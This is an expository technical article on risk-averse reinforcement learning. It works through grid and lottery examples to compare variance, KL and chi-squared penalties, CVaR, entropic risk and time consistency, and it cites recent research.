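# Risk-averse reinforcement learning with caution penalties: KL divergence, variance, and convex and nonconvex choices

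## Background: how an agent learns, and why average reward is not enough

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by acting. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Standard methods maximise the average of this total. Risk-averse methods maximise that average minus a penalty, and the penalty grows when outcomes vary widely or when the agent strays from behaviour people already trust. The agent gives up some reward for protection against some harm. The choice of penalty determines which harm it guards against and whether an algorithm can reliably find the best behaviour.

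### A grid with a pit

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. One run of a policy produces rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their discounted sum:

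X = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here is a small example, with γ = 0.9.

```
A   B   C
S   P   G
   pit
```

The agent starts at S and has to reach G. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that reaching G gives 20 and falling into the pit gives −50. Tile P slopes towards the pit, so an agent that steps right from P reaches G 95% of the time and falls into the pit the other 5%. Both outcomes end the run.

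The short route goes through P. Its return is −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 if the agent doesn't fall and −1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −46 if it does, and averages 13.85. On the long route, through A, B and C, the agent never slips, so the return is always −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 20 = 11.87.

### Why the average accepts the pit

An agent that maximises expected return takes the short route and falls in one run out of twenty. The agent has learned correctly, and more training would only reinforce this choice. An average weights each outcome by its probability, so a fall that loses 63 points of return lowers the average by 3.15, while the detour lowers it by 5.13 because that loss is certain. With these rewards, the agent would keep taking the short route until the chance of a fall passed about 8%.

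Increasing the penalty for falling into the pit can make the agent take the long route, but the penalty required depends on the probability of an accident. In this grid, it must exceed 94. More generally, if p is the chance of slipping, the penalty must exceed 5.7/p − 20, which is 550 when p is 1% and 5,680 when p is 0.1%. The designer therefore has to know how rare the accident is to set the penalty, and rare accidents are the ones with the least data.

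*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces an example from Heger (1994) in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and another has 310 + 2γ. In the worst case, the first policy returns 44 + 2γ, while the second still returns 310 + 2γ. A risk-neutral agent, which considers only expected return, chooses the first policy and gives up 266 points of worst-case return for one more point on average.

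Sometimes that is the right trade. A firm that runs ten thousand cheap robots and cares only about the total should want the higher average, since the gains make up for the losses. Caution matters when they can't, as with a patient, a car with people in it, or a single expensive machine. Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, add that counting accidents is not enough when some are inevitable, because their severity matters too. For example, if a storm drain must sometimes overflow, a small overflow is better than a large one. More recently, Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, start from the same weakness of expected reward and list healthcare, finance, robotics and driving as fields where it matters.

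At the other extreme, an agent can maximise its worst-case return. It then treats a slip with probability 5% the same as a slip with probability one in a billion, which tends to work poorly. García and Fernández report that Gaskett (2003) tested a worst-case learning algorithm on a cliff-edge grid with random slips and found it extremely pessimistic. Most of the literature on risk is about finding an objective between the average and the worst case.

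While learning, an agent usually tries random actions now and then to find out what they do, and these can also do damage. The textbook chapter *On-Policy Learning* gives the example of a robot whose route passes near the top of a flight of stairs. The route may be optimal if the robot never missteps, but dangerous while it is still experimenting. García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning into methods that change how the agent explores and methods that change what it maximises. Risk penalties are in the second group, although changing what the agent maximises also changes how it explores.

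### Where the agent spends its time

A policy says what to do in each state. For many purposes it is easier to work with a description of where the policy leads. The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s taking action a, on average over runs:

d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes this factor, but *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) leaves it out of its main variable, so the occupancies there sum to 1/(1 − γ) and differ only in scale.

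For the grid, suppose the agent stays still forever after a run ends and earns nothing more. The average reward for stepping right from P is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × (−50) = 16.5.

| State and action | Average reward | d, short route | d, long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, right | −1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| P, right | 16.5 | 0.09 | 0 |
| S, up | −1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A, right | −1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B, right | −1 | 0 | 0.081 |
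| C, down | 20 | 0 | 0.0729 |
| Run over | 0 | 0.81 | 0.6561 |

Multiplying each occupancy by its reward and adding the results gives −0.1 + 1.485 = 1.385 for the short route and 1.187 for the long route. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.1 recovers the expected returns, 13.85 and 11.87. So expected return is the sum of occupancy times reward, up to that constant, and we can calculate it without the sequence of moves.

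The occupancy also determines the policy in every state the agent visits. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) gives the rule that the probability of action a in state s is d(s, a) divided by the sum of d(s, ·) over all actions. For example, an agent that tosses a fair coin at S to choose between "right" and "up" has occupancy 0.05 on each, so the rule gives each action a probability of one half.

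The coin-tossing agent's occupancy lies exactly halfway between those of the two routes, and its expected return, 12.86, is halfway between theirs. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the possible occupancies of a finite MDP form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are the occupancies of the deterministic policies. Expected return is a linear function on this solid, so it always reaches its maximum at some corner, and finding the best policy is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. A caution penalty is another function of the occupancy d, which the agent multiplies by a weight c and subtracts from the expected return.

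The occupancy is an average over runs, so it doesn't show how time is distributed among them. Of the short route's 0.81 under "run over", 0.0405 is time at the bottom of the pit. That number would be the same whether one run in twenty ended there for good or every run spent a small part of its time there.

### Variance, two divergences, and convexity

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, Var(X) = E[(X − E[X])²]. It is 0.95 × 0.05 × 63² ≈ 188.5 for the short route and 0 for the long route. Subtracting only 0.011 times the variance from the expected return is enough to put the long route ahead. But variance counts good luck as well as bad. In *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) compare a sure payment of 50 with a 5% chance of 1,000 and otherwise nothing. Both are worth 50 on average, but the gamble has a variance of 47,500.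 Nearly all of that variance comes from the chance of winning, and the gamble can never lose money.

The next two quantities compare probability distributions. Suppose a trusted reference policy q goes up at S with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and a trained policy p does each half the time. KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) is the average log-ratio under p:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51

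It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it is not symmetric: with p and q exchanged the result is about 0.37. Chi-squared divergence uses squared ratios:

χ²(p‖q) = Σ p²/q − 1 = 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 − 1 ≈ 1.78

Chi-squared grows much faster than KL when q gives very little probability to an action that p favours. Lowering the reference's probability of going right from 0.1 to 0.01 raises KL about threefold, to 1.61, and chi-squared nearly fourteenfold, to 24.25. If that probability is zero, both are infinite. Both are φ-divergences, which Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz define as the average of φ(p/q) under q, for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. KL comes from φ(t) = t log t − t + 1 and chi-squared from φ(t) = (t − 1)².

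A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For example, f(x) = x² is convex. The line between its points at x = 0 and x = 2 has height 2 at x = 1, where the function's value is 1. If a point on a convex function is lower than all nearby points, it is the lowest point overall, so a method that keeps moving to lower points can't get stuck somewhere worse. When the penalty is convex in d, maximising expected return minus the penalty is tractable for the same reason.

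Whether a function is convex can depend on whether its argument is the outcomes themselves or the probabilities of reaching them, so a claim of convexity needs to specify which. Variance is convex in the outcomes but not in the probabilities. KL divergence is convex in the probabilities.

### Three sources of harm

So far the agent has known the grid exactly, and its only uncertainty has come from chance. Machine learning researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the part of uncertainty that differs each time someone repeats an experiment, and more training does not reduce it. The agent slips on the tile at P 5% of the time, however well it knows the tile.

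The agent's model can also be wrong because the agent lacks knowledge. This epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more and better data, unlike the system's inherent randomness. García and Fernández also distinguish inherent randomness from parameters that aren't known exactly, and *R2L* (2025) attributes risk to both. Suppose the agent has crossed P twenty times without a fall, which happens 36% of the time when the true chance of a slip is 5%. If it estimates probabilities by counting, it now estimates the chance of a slip as zero. The variance of the short route in its model is then zero, and so is a variance penalty calculated from that model, even though the agent could still fall into the pit. A penalty on actions with few trials would have been greater than zero.

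Harm can also come from the reward. Designers seldom write down everything they care about, so the agent trains on a proxy reward that only approximates what they want. If tile B held a bed of seedlings and the rewards stayed the same, the long route would still return 11.87 every time, with no variance and no bad tail, but the agent would trample the seedlings every time it took that route. A penalty on the spread of returns would cause this harm by steering the agent onto the long route, whereas a risk-neutral agent would go past the pit and leave the seedlings alone.

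A penalty helps only with the source of harm that it measures. A penalty for straying from a trusted policy could save the seedlings if that policy is that of a gardener who always walks around them through P. But the same penalty would also keep the agent on the route beside the pit, because the gardener walks there.

Some methods try to compensate for a faulty reward by measuring uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines the disagreement among several neural networks that each estimate an action's long-run value with the spread of human annotators' scores for that action. The method relies on an explicit assumption that some function of this uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. This is plausible for situations that are new to everyone, but it fails when the annotators share a blind spot. If five annotators have all overlooked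 the seedlings, they will give the same score and the spread will be zero.

### From portfolios to agents

Most of these tools came from finance and operations research. In 1952 Harry Markowitz proposed judging investment portfolios by the mean and variance of their returns. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) brought risk into sequential decisions by maximising a certain equivalent, the sure amount a decision maker would accept in place of a gamble. *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (Jaquette, 1976) developed a criterion from exponential utility, which weights losses more steeply the larger they are. According to Wang and Chapman, exponential utility was the usual choice in control engineering until the early 2000s. In finance, *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sound measure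 of risk should have, and *Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) extended the idea to a wider class, the convex risk measures. Machine learning adopted these ideas one at a time. Heger introduced expected utility, mean-variance and a quantile-like measure to the field in 1994. A version of Q-learning (a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from experience) for exponential utility followed in 2002. Coherent and convex measures arrived later, through work by Tamar and others that *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) reviews. Nearly all of this work measures the risk of the total return, but in 2020 Zhang and colleagues applied the penalty to the occupancy measure instead and named it caution.

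## Convex risk measures and the worst case inside them

A risk measure turns an uncertain return X into a single number ρ(X), which is easiest to think of as a deposit. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires each owner to deposit enough money to cover the costs the robot might incur. A risk-neutral agency asks for the average loss, and an extremely cautious one asks for the worst. Föllmer and Knispel, in *Convex Risk Measures*, describe ρ(X) in financial terms as the smallest sure amount that makes X acceptable when added to it. If ρ(X) is negative, X is acceptable with money to spare. The certainty equivalent, which Howard and Matheson call the certain equivalent, is −ρ(X).

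### What the axioms require

A convex risk measure has three properties:

- It is monotone: if X ≥ Y in every case, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- It is cash-invariant: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m for every sure amount m.
- It is convex: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for every λ between 0 and 1.

A coherent risk measure also satisfies ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for every λ ≥ 0, so doubling all outcomes doubles the deposit.

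Monotonicity means that if one policy does at least as well as another in every outcome, the agent never rates it as riskier. Cash-invariance means that adding a fixed bonus to every run lowers the deposit by exactly that bonus and does not change the ranking of policies. It also keeps ρ in the same units as reward.

Convexity requires that splitting a job between two equally risky robots be no riskier than giving one robot the whole job. Suppose two robots each do half of the work and independently take the short route past the pit from the grid example, where a run returns 17 with probability 95% and −46 with probability 5%. The joint return is the average of the two. Value at risk (VaR), which banks have used widely, can rate this split as riskier. VaR at the 7% level is the smallest deposit that keeps the chance of a shortfall at 7% or less. A single robot falls only 5% of the time, so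 the fall doesn't affect its VaR, which is −17. With two robots, the chance that at least one falls is 9.75%, which exceeds 7%, so the VaR rises to 14.5.

VaR also ignores how bad the outcomes beyond its threshold are. Majumdar and Pavone compare costs of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, to costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. The second set has the lower VaR at 30%, 1.99 rather than 2.

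Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids both problems. It is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, and there is a formula for it that doesn't require sorting them:

CVaR(X) = max over z of { z − E[(z − X)⁺]/α }

The superscript + replaces negative values with zero, and the best z is the outcome at the edge of the worst fraction. For one robot, the worst 7% of runs consists of the 5% that end in the pit and another 2% that succeed, so CVaR is (0.05 × (−46) + 0.02 × 17)/0.07 = −28. For the pair it is about −15.6. A higher CVaR is better, so the risk measure is −CVaR, which is coherent. Föllmer and Knispel explain that every convex risk measure that depends only on the distribution of X is a worst case over weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, minus a penalty that depends on the weights. According to Majumdar and Pavone, the Basel Committee, which sets standards for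 banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk in 2014.

It is less clear whether a robot should always value diversification. Majumdar and Pavone give the example of a humanoid whose cost adds the tilt of its torso to the error in its gaze. The robot can't control its torso and gaze separately, so it is hard to say what their separate risks would mean. They leave open whether the diversification axiom should apply to such low-level control.

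The axiom requires convexity in the outcomes, not in the probabilities. When an agent tosses a coin to choose between two routes, a convex risk measure can assign the coin toss a higher risk than the average of the two routes' risks.

### An adversary who pays to change the odds

The axioms have a consequence that isn't obvious from reading them. Föllmer and Schied extended an earlier theorem on coherent measures to show that convex risk measures take the form

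ρ(X) = sup over Q of { E_Q[−X] − α(Q) }

Here P is the agent's model of how its runs turn out, and Q is some other distribution over the same outcomes. An adversary wants the expected loss to be as large as possible and may replace P with any Q, but has to pay a price α(Q) for doing so. Staying at P is normally free. The risk of X is the most the adversary can gain after paying. (The price function α(Q) has nothing to do with the fraction α in CVaR.)

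A formula of this kind satisfies the axioms. For any fixed Q, the expression in braces never rises when outcomes improve, falls by m when a constant m is added to X, and is affine in X. The maximum over Q keeps the first two properties, and it is convex because it is a maximum of affine functions.

The converse is more surprising, because no adversary appears in the axioms. A convex function is the upper envelope of the planes that touch it from below, and each plane puts a weight on each outcome. Monotonicity makes these weights non-negative and cash-invariance makes them sum to 1, so they are probabilities, and the height of the plane gives the penalty. With finitely many outcomes this argument is nearly the whole proof, while infinite sets need extra continuity conditions. Anyone who accepts the three axioms therefore acts as if the probabilities might be worse than P, by an amount that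 the penalty function determines.

For a coherent risk measure, the penalty on each distribution is either zero or infinite, so the adversary can choose any distribution within a fixed set but none outside it. For −CVaR, the set contains every distribution Q that multiplies no probability by more than 1/α. At the 10% level, the adversary can make any outcome up to ten times as likely, and it does the most harm by putting all the probability on the worst tenth of cases.

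Föllmer and Knispel describe the distributions Q as plausible models, with the penalty function setting how seriously each is taken, and compare them to stress tests. The same formula also gives some protection against errors in P.

### KL as the price

Suppose the adversary pays α(Q) = KL(Q‖P)/β, so that a larger β makes changing the odds cheaper. The problem has an exact solution. Let Z = E_P[exp(−βX)] and define a new distribution

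Q* = P · exp(−βX)/Z

Taking logarithms gives −βX = log(Q*/P) + log Z. Substituting this for X in the adversary's objective gives

E_Q[−X] − KL(Q‖P)/β
= (1/β) { log Z + E_Q[log(Q*/P)] − E_Q[log(Q/P)] }
= (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(Q‖Q*)

Only the last term depends on Q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the adversary does best by choosing Q = Q*. What remains is the entropic risk measure:

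ρ(X) = (1/β) log E_P[exp(−βX)]

The worst distribution tilts P exponentially towards bad outcomes, so each unit of lost return multiplies an outcome's relative probability by e^β. In the grid, an agent with this measure switches to the long route at β ≈ 0.0155, where the chance of a fall is 5% under P and about 12% under the worst distribution.

The certainty equivalent approaches the mean as β approaches 0 and the worst case as β grows without limit. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the certainty equivalent the entropic risk measure and notes that there is no consensus on the sign of β. Readers comparing papers therefore need to check the sign. In the formula Jonnalagadda and colleagues use, a positive β makes the agent seek risk.

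Under the entropic measure, the risks of independent returns add up. Föllmer and Knispel point out that the charge per position therefore doesn't fall towards the expected loss as a portfolio grows. A firm that applies the measure with a fixed β to the total return of ten thousand independent robots will be exactly as cautious about each robot as an owner who has only one.

Another option is to cap the adversary's KL(Q‖P) at c instead of penalizing it. The gap between expected and worst-case return per robot then shrinks roughly as σ√(2c/n), where n is the number of robots and σ is the standard deviation of one robot's return. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that the penalty and the constraint are equivalent, with the risk parameter acting as the Lagrange multiplier, which is the penalty weight at which the adversary's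 best choice lies exactly at the cap. This weight depends on X, so a fixed cap, which gives a coherent risk measure, can rank the same policies differently from a fixed weight, which gives the entropic one.

KL is therefore the penalty inside a risk measure of return, not a risk measure of return itself. It doesn't depend on the return X. If every run returned 1,000 less, KL(Q‖P) would stay the same, whereas cash-invariance requires the risk to rise by 1,000. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists the entropic measure as the risk measure and KL/β as its penalty function.

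The valuation also depends on who chooses Q. If the agent chooses Q to maximise E_Q[X] − KL(Q‖P)/β, the same algebra gives (1/β) log E_P[exp(βX)]. This is at least E_P[X], so it is a risk-seeking valuation of P. *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) uses this duality to connect risk sensitivity with KL penalties, and notes that the direction of optimisation determines the attitude to risk. A KL penalty on an agent's own behaviour doesn't by itself make the agent averse to variation in its return, though it may be a good idea for other reasons.

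### Chi-squared as the price

Now let the adversary pay α(Q) = χ²(Q‖P)/(2θ). Write Y = Q/P for the factor by which the adversary multiplies each probability, and μ for the mean of X under P. The average of Y under P is 1, and χ²(Q‖P) = E_P[(Y − 1)²]. From the agent's side, the adversary is minimising expected return plus the price. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2026), in *Cash-invariant hull representation of divergence preferences*, solve the case θ = 1 by completing the square, and the general case works the same way:

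E_Q[X] + χ²(Q‖P)/(2θ)
= μ + E_P[(Y − 1)(X − μ)] + E_P[(Y − 1)²]/(2θ)
= μ − (θ/2) Var(X) + E_P[(Y − 1 + θ(X − μ))²]/(2θ)

The last term is a square, so the adversary minimizes it to zero by choosing Y = 1 − θ(X − μ). The certainty equivalent is then E[X] − (θ/2) Var(X), the mean-variance rule. This solution is valid only if no outcome exceeds the mean by more than 1/θ. Otherwise Y is negative for some outcomes, and Q assigns them negative probabilities.

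For small β the entropic measure turns into the same rule. Expand the exponential, then use log(1 + u) ≈ u − u²/2:

(1/β) log E[exp(−βX)]
≈ (1/β) log(1 − βE[X] + (β²/2) E[X²])
≈ −E[X] + (β/2)(E[X²] − E[X]²)
= −E[X] + (β/2) Var(X)

Jonnalagadda and colleagues derive this with the opposite sign for β. When X has a normal distribution, the formula is exact for every β. The two rules agree when Q is close to P because KL(Q‖P) is then approximately half of χ²(Q‖P), so an adversary with β = θ faces almost the same penalty under either. When Q is further from P, the rules differ. The chi-squared adversary's factor Y rises linearly as outcomes get worse, while the KL adversary's rises exponentially.

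### One lottery under several rules

An agent can choose between a sure 1 and a lottery that pays 2 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. The lottery has mean 1.3 and variance 0.9 × 0.1 × 7² = 4.41.

| Rule | Adversary's probability of −5 | Value of the lottery | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10% | 1.30 | Lottery |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 18% | 1.03 | Lottery |
| Mean-variance, θ = 0.1 | 16% | 1.08 | Lottery |
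| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 79% | −0.88 | Sure 1 |
| Mean-variance, θ = 0.5 | 41.5% | 0.20 | Sure 1 |
| 10% CVaR | 100% | −5 | Sure 1 |

At β = 0.5, the lottery's expected return under the worst-case distribution Q* is about −3.50. Adding back the penalty of 2.63 for choosing that distribution gives a risk-adjusted value of −0.88. The variance formula is off by only 0.05 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.5 it overestimates the value by more than 1. This is because it measures risk only by the lottery's spread and ignores that the rare outcome is a loss.

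CVaR at 10% is −5 because the loss is exactly the worst tenth of outcomes. It would still be −5 if the other nine tenths were worth 200, whereas the entropic value would rise. CVaR at 20% would be −1.5, the average of the loss and an equal share of wins.

The entropic agent's choice also depends on the stakes. At β = 0.1, it prefers this lottery to a sure 1. If every amount is five times as large, the lottery pays 10 or −25, its certainty equivalent is about −4.4, and the agent prefers the sure 5. Multiplying the rewards by five has the same effect on choices as multiplying β by five. This dependence on scale is why the entropic measure is convex but not coherent. A designer may want an agent to accept small gambles and refuse large ones of the same shape, but a designer who rescales the rewards also has to rescale β or θ. CVaR needs no adjustment.

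### When more reward counts against the agent

None of the adversary's probabilities was negative in that lottery, but they can become negative when the unusual outcome is a gain. For example, a lottery that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9. An agent that puts a weight of 0.2 on variance values it at 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −0.8, so it prefers a sure 0 even though the lottery never pays less than 0.

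This breaks monotonicity. A weight of 0.2 means θ = 0.4, so the adversary's solution multiplies the probability of winning by 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −2.6. The win then has a negative probability in the calculation, so increasing the prize lowers the lottery's value.

Majumdar and Pavone give an example with two robot controllers. Over four equally likely disturbances, one has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the other has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first never costs more than the second, but with a weight of 1 on variance, its mean-variance score is 3.75 and the second's is 3.4375, so the second ranks as better. They wrongly list cash-invariance among the axioms that mean-variance fails. Adding a constant to every cost doesn't change the variance, so mean-variance satisfies cash-invariance. It is also convex in the outcomes, so monotonicity is the only one of the three axioms for a convex risk measure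 that it fails.

Forbidding negative probabilities fixes this. The adversary then uses Y = θ(k − X)⁺, where the cap k is chosen so that Y averages 1, and the result is monotone mean-variance. It equals the ordinary mean-variance value of the return with every outcome above k lowered to k. For the lottery above, k is about 2.78 and the value is 0.14. The adversary incurs a penalty of 0.14 by giving the win zero probability, and the agent now prefers the lottery to nothing.

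Černý (2019), in *Semimartingale theory of monotone mean–variance portfolio allocation*, uses an equivalent definition in which the agent may throw away any part of its return before the mean-variance rule is applied. Because the agent can discard a windfall, receiving one never makes it worse off. Černý and colleagues describe this as the minimal monotone modification of mean-variance, and it agrees with mean-variance whenever no outcome is more than 1/θ above the mean.

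Extra reward above the cap no longer lowers the lottery's value, but it doesn't raise it either, so prizes of 10 and 1,000 both give a value of 0.14. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, object that a sensible agent would always take the larger prize. Their example compares payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 5, each across four equally likely states. With θ = 2, ordinary mean-variance ranks the first higher, and the monotone version ranks them equally because it caps the payoffs in both at 2.5. They solve this by putting a positive floor under Y, so that the adversary can never remove an outcome completely. The floor is another parameter that the designer has to choose in advance.

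Penalties on upward surprises can also distort learned behaviour. In *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) penalised the variance of each step's reward separately. In their grid, the reward is −1 for each ordinary step, +35 for reaching the goal and −35 for hitting an obstacle, and 8% of moves are random. At intermediate levels of risk aversion, the agent still took the risky corridor but made a couple of waiting moves before stepping onto the goal. They suggest this is probably because noise delays many runs, which makes it unhelpful to set a high reward target for the earliest possible arrival step. With a low target, collecting 35 at that step would be a large deviation. The paper also defines a monotone version, in which the penalty on a windfall grows linearly rather than quadratically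 once the windfall passes a threshold.

### Two inequalities for errors

The same algebra limits how much an error can grow when behaviour changes. Let φ be the error in some estimate, such as a learned reward. Suppose its designers have checked it on outcomes from P, and the agent now produces outcomes from Q. Since the entropic measure is the most that the KL adversary can gain, no Q can do better, and putting φ in place of −X gives

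E_Q[φ] ≤ (1/β) { KL(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(βφ)] }

Ohnishi and Honorio (2020), in *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds*, list this with β = 1 and attribute the underlying formula to Donsker and Varadhan. The chi-squared version in their paper is the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality:

(E_Q[φ] − E_P[φ])² ≤ χ²(Q‖P) · Var_P(φ)

The chi-squared bound follows from the mean-variance formula by choosing the θ that makes it tightest. It applies to any error with finite variance under P. The KL bound requires a stronger condition, that the average of exp(βφ) is finite for some β > 0. This condition fails when large errors aren't rare enough, and the right-hand side of the KL inequality is then infinite.

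Even when both bounds are finite, the expected error can be large while the KL divergence is small. Suppose the error is 1,000 in one case in a million and otherwise zero, so its variance is about 1. If training raises the probability of that case to 1%, the expected error rises from 0.001 to 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, while chi-squared is about 100. If the case were a million times rarer under P and the error a thousand times larger, the variance would still be about 1. If the agent again reached the case 1% of the time, the expected error would be 10,000. KL would be only about 0.22, while chi-squared would be about 100 million.

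## Risk measures of the total return, and why planning becomes hard

A risk measure scores the return of a whole run, but an agent has to choose one action at a time. When the score is the average return, Richard Bellman's recursion lets the agent choose each action in a way that maximizes the score of the whole run. The recursion does not hold for most risk measures, and each workaround has a drawback.

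### Planning backwards

Let V(s) be the highest expected return the agent can get from state s onwards. Bellman's equation is

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′) }

In the grid with the pit, we compute values backward, starting next to the goal. C is worth 20, so B is worth −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17 and A is worth −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3. P is worth 16.5. At S, going up is therefore worth 11.87 and going right is worth 13.85. The agent only has to compare these two numbers at S. It doesn't have to list complete routes, whose number can grow exponentially with the length of a run.

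The recursion depends on two properties of averages. First, the average return of a run is the average of its possible continuations' average returns, so the recursion needs only one number per state. Second, improving the continuation from one state can never make the whole plan worse. Both properties can fail for risk measures of the total return, and Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the first fails for most of them.

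### A choice that reverses

Suppose an agent maximises CVaR at the 50% level, the average of the worst half of outcomes. The run starts with a fair coin flip. On heads, the agent receives a reward of 100 and the run ends. On tails, it receives nothing and chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble with equal chances of −2 and 10.

| Plan if the coin pays nothing | Possible returns | CVaR before the toss | CVaR after a losing toss |
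|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0 | 100 (50%), 0 (50%) | 0 | 0 |
| Take the gamble | 100 (50%), 10 (25%), −2 (25%) | 4 | −2 |

Before the toss, the worst half of runs is the half in which the coin pays nothing. Both of the gamble's outcomes fall in that half, so the agent values the gamble at their average, 4, and plans to take it. After a losing toss, the worst half of the remaining outcomes is the −2 alone, so the same criterion leads the agent to refuse.

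*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) calls a risk measure time-consistent if, whenever two plans give the same result now and one is at least as safe from the next step on, that plan is also at least as safe now. CVaR is time-inconsistent here because the sure 0 is safer after the toss but riskier before it. An agent that plans backwards with CVaR at every state would choose the sure 0 and get a CVaR of 0 for the whole run, although a CVaR of 4 was available.

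A fixed criterion for the whole run therefore means that the agent's attitude to risk changes during the run. At the 80% level, the worst 80% of runs would contain every run with a losing toss and 60% of those with a winning one. If the agent also had a choice after winning, it would be risk-neutral after losing and would consider only the worst 60% of outcomes after winning. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* describes the same pattern, in which good luck makes the agent more cautious.

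The mathematics alone doesn't determine which choice is the mistake. An owner who will judge the robot by complete runs should want it to gamble, but someone who takes over after a losing toss has little reason to care about the 100 that didn't come. The reversal only causes harm if the agent recomputes its plan partway through. It can stick to the original plan instead, but then it has to remember something about what has already happened. For expected return, there is always an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, while for CVaR there may be no such policy.

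### The entropic measure, and caution that fades

The entropic measure escapes the reversal because the exponential of a sum is a product. If a step pays r and the rest of the run pays X′, then exp(−β(r + X′)) = exp(−βr) · exp(−βX′), and the first factor is already known. Let U(s) be the best certainty equivalent from state s. Without discounting,

U(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) − (1/β) log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(−βU(s′)) }

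In the coin example, the branch that pays 100 adds the same amount to the average exponential whatever the agent plans to do in the other branch, so it can't change the ranking. Both before and after the toss, the agent refuses the gamble if β is above about 0.34 and accepts it if β is lower.

Discounting complicates this because the rest of the run now enters as γX′, and exp(−βγX′) is what an agent with risk aversion βγ would use. After t steps the effective risk aversion is βγᵗ. In the grid, an agent takes the long route when its risk aversion is above 0.0155, so an agent with β = 0.02 takes it. But if the agent has to wait three steps before it starts from S, its effective risk aversion there is 0.02 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0146, and it walks past the pit. The optimal policy therefore depends on the time step as well as the state, and in the distant future it is close to risk-neutral. This is odd for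 a safety measure, since a fall at the hundredth step does as much harm as a fall at the first.

Learning the entropic measure from experience is also prone to numerical problems. An algorithm can learn the average of exp(−βX) directly, because single observed transitions give unbiased estimates of it, but the exponential of a large return overflows or vanishes. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) tried this on a standard task, balancing a pole on a cart, with two risk-averse and two risk-seeking settings. The algorithm learned an optimal policy in only one of the four. They then had the network output the logarithm of the exponential value, rescaled the gradients within each batch and clipped them, after which all four settings worked.

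Their full algorithm is an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. They tested it on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They added zero-mean random noise to the reward in part of each robot's track, with a standard deviation of 10 for two of the robots and 7 for the third. This noise doesn't change the average reward, so avoiding it is a sign of risk aversion. Over ten training runs per task, their agents spent little time in the noisy regions and earned more reward than an earlier entropic actor-critic on all three robots. Compared with a method that penalises the variance of rewards, they did about equally well on two robots and better on the third.

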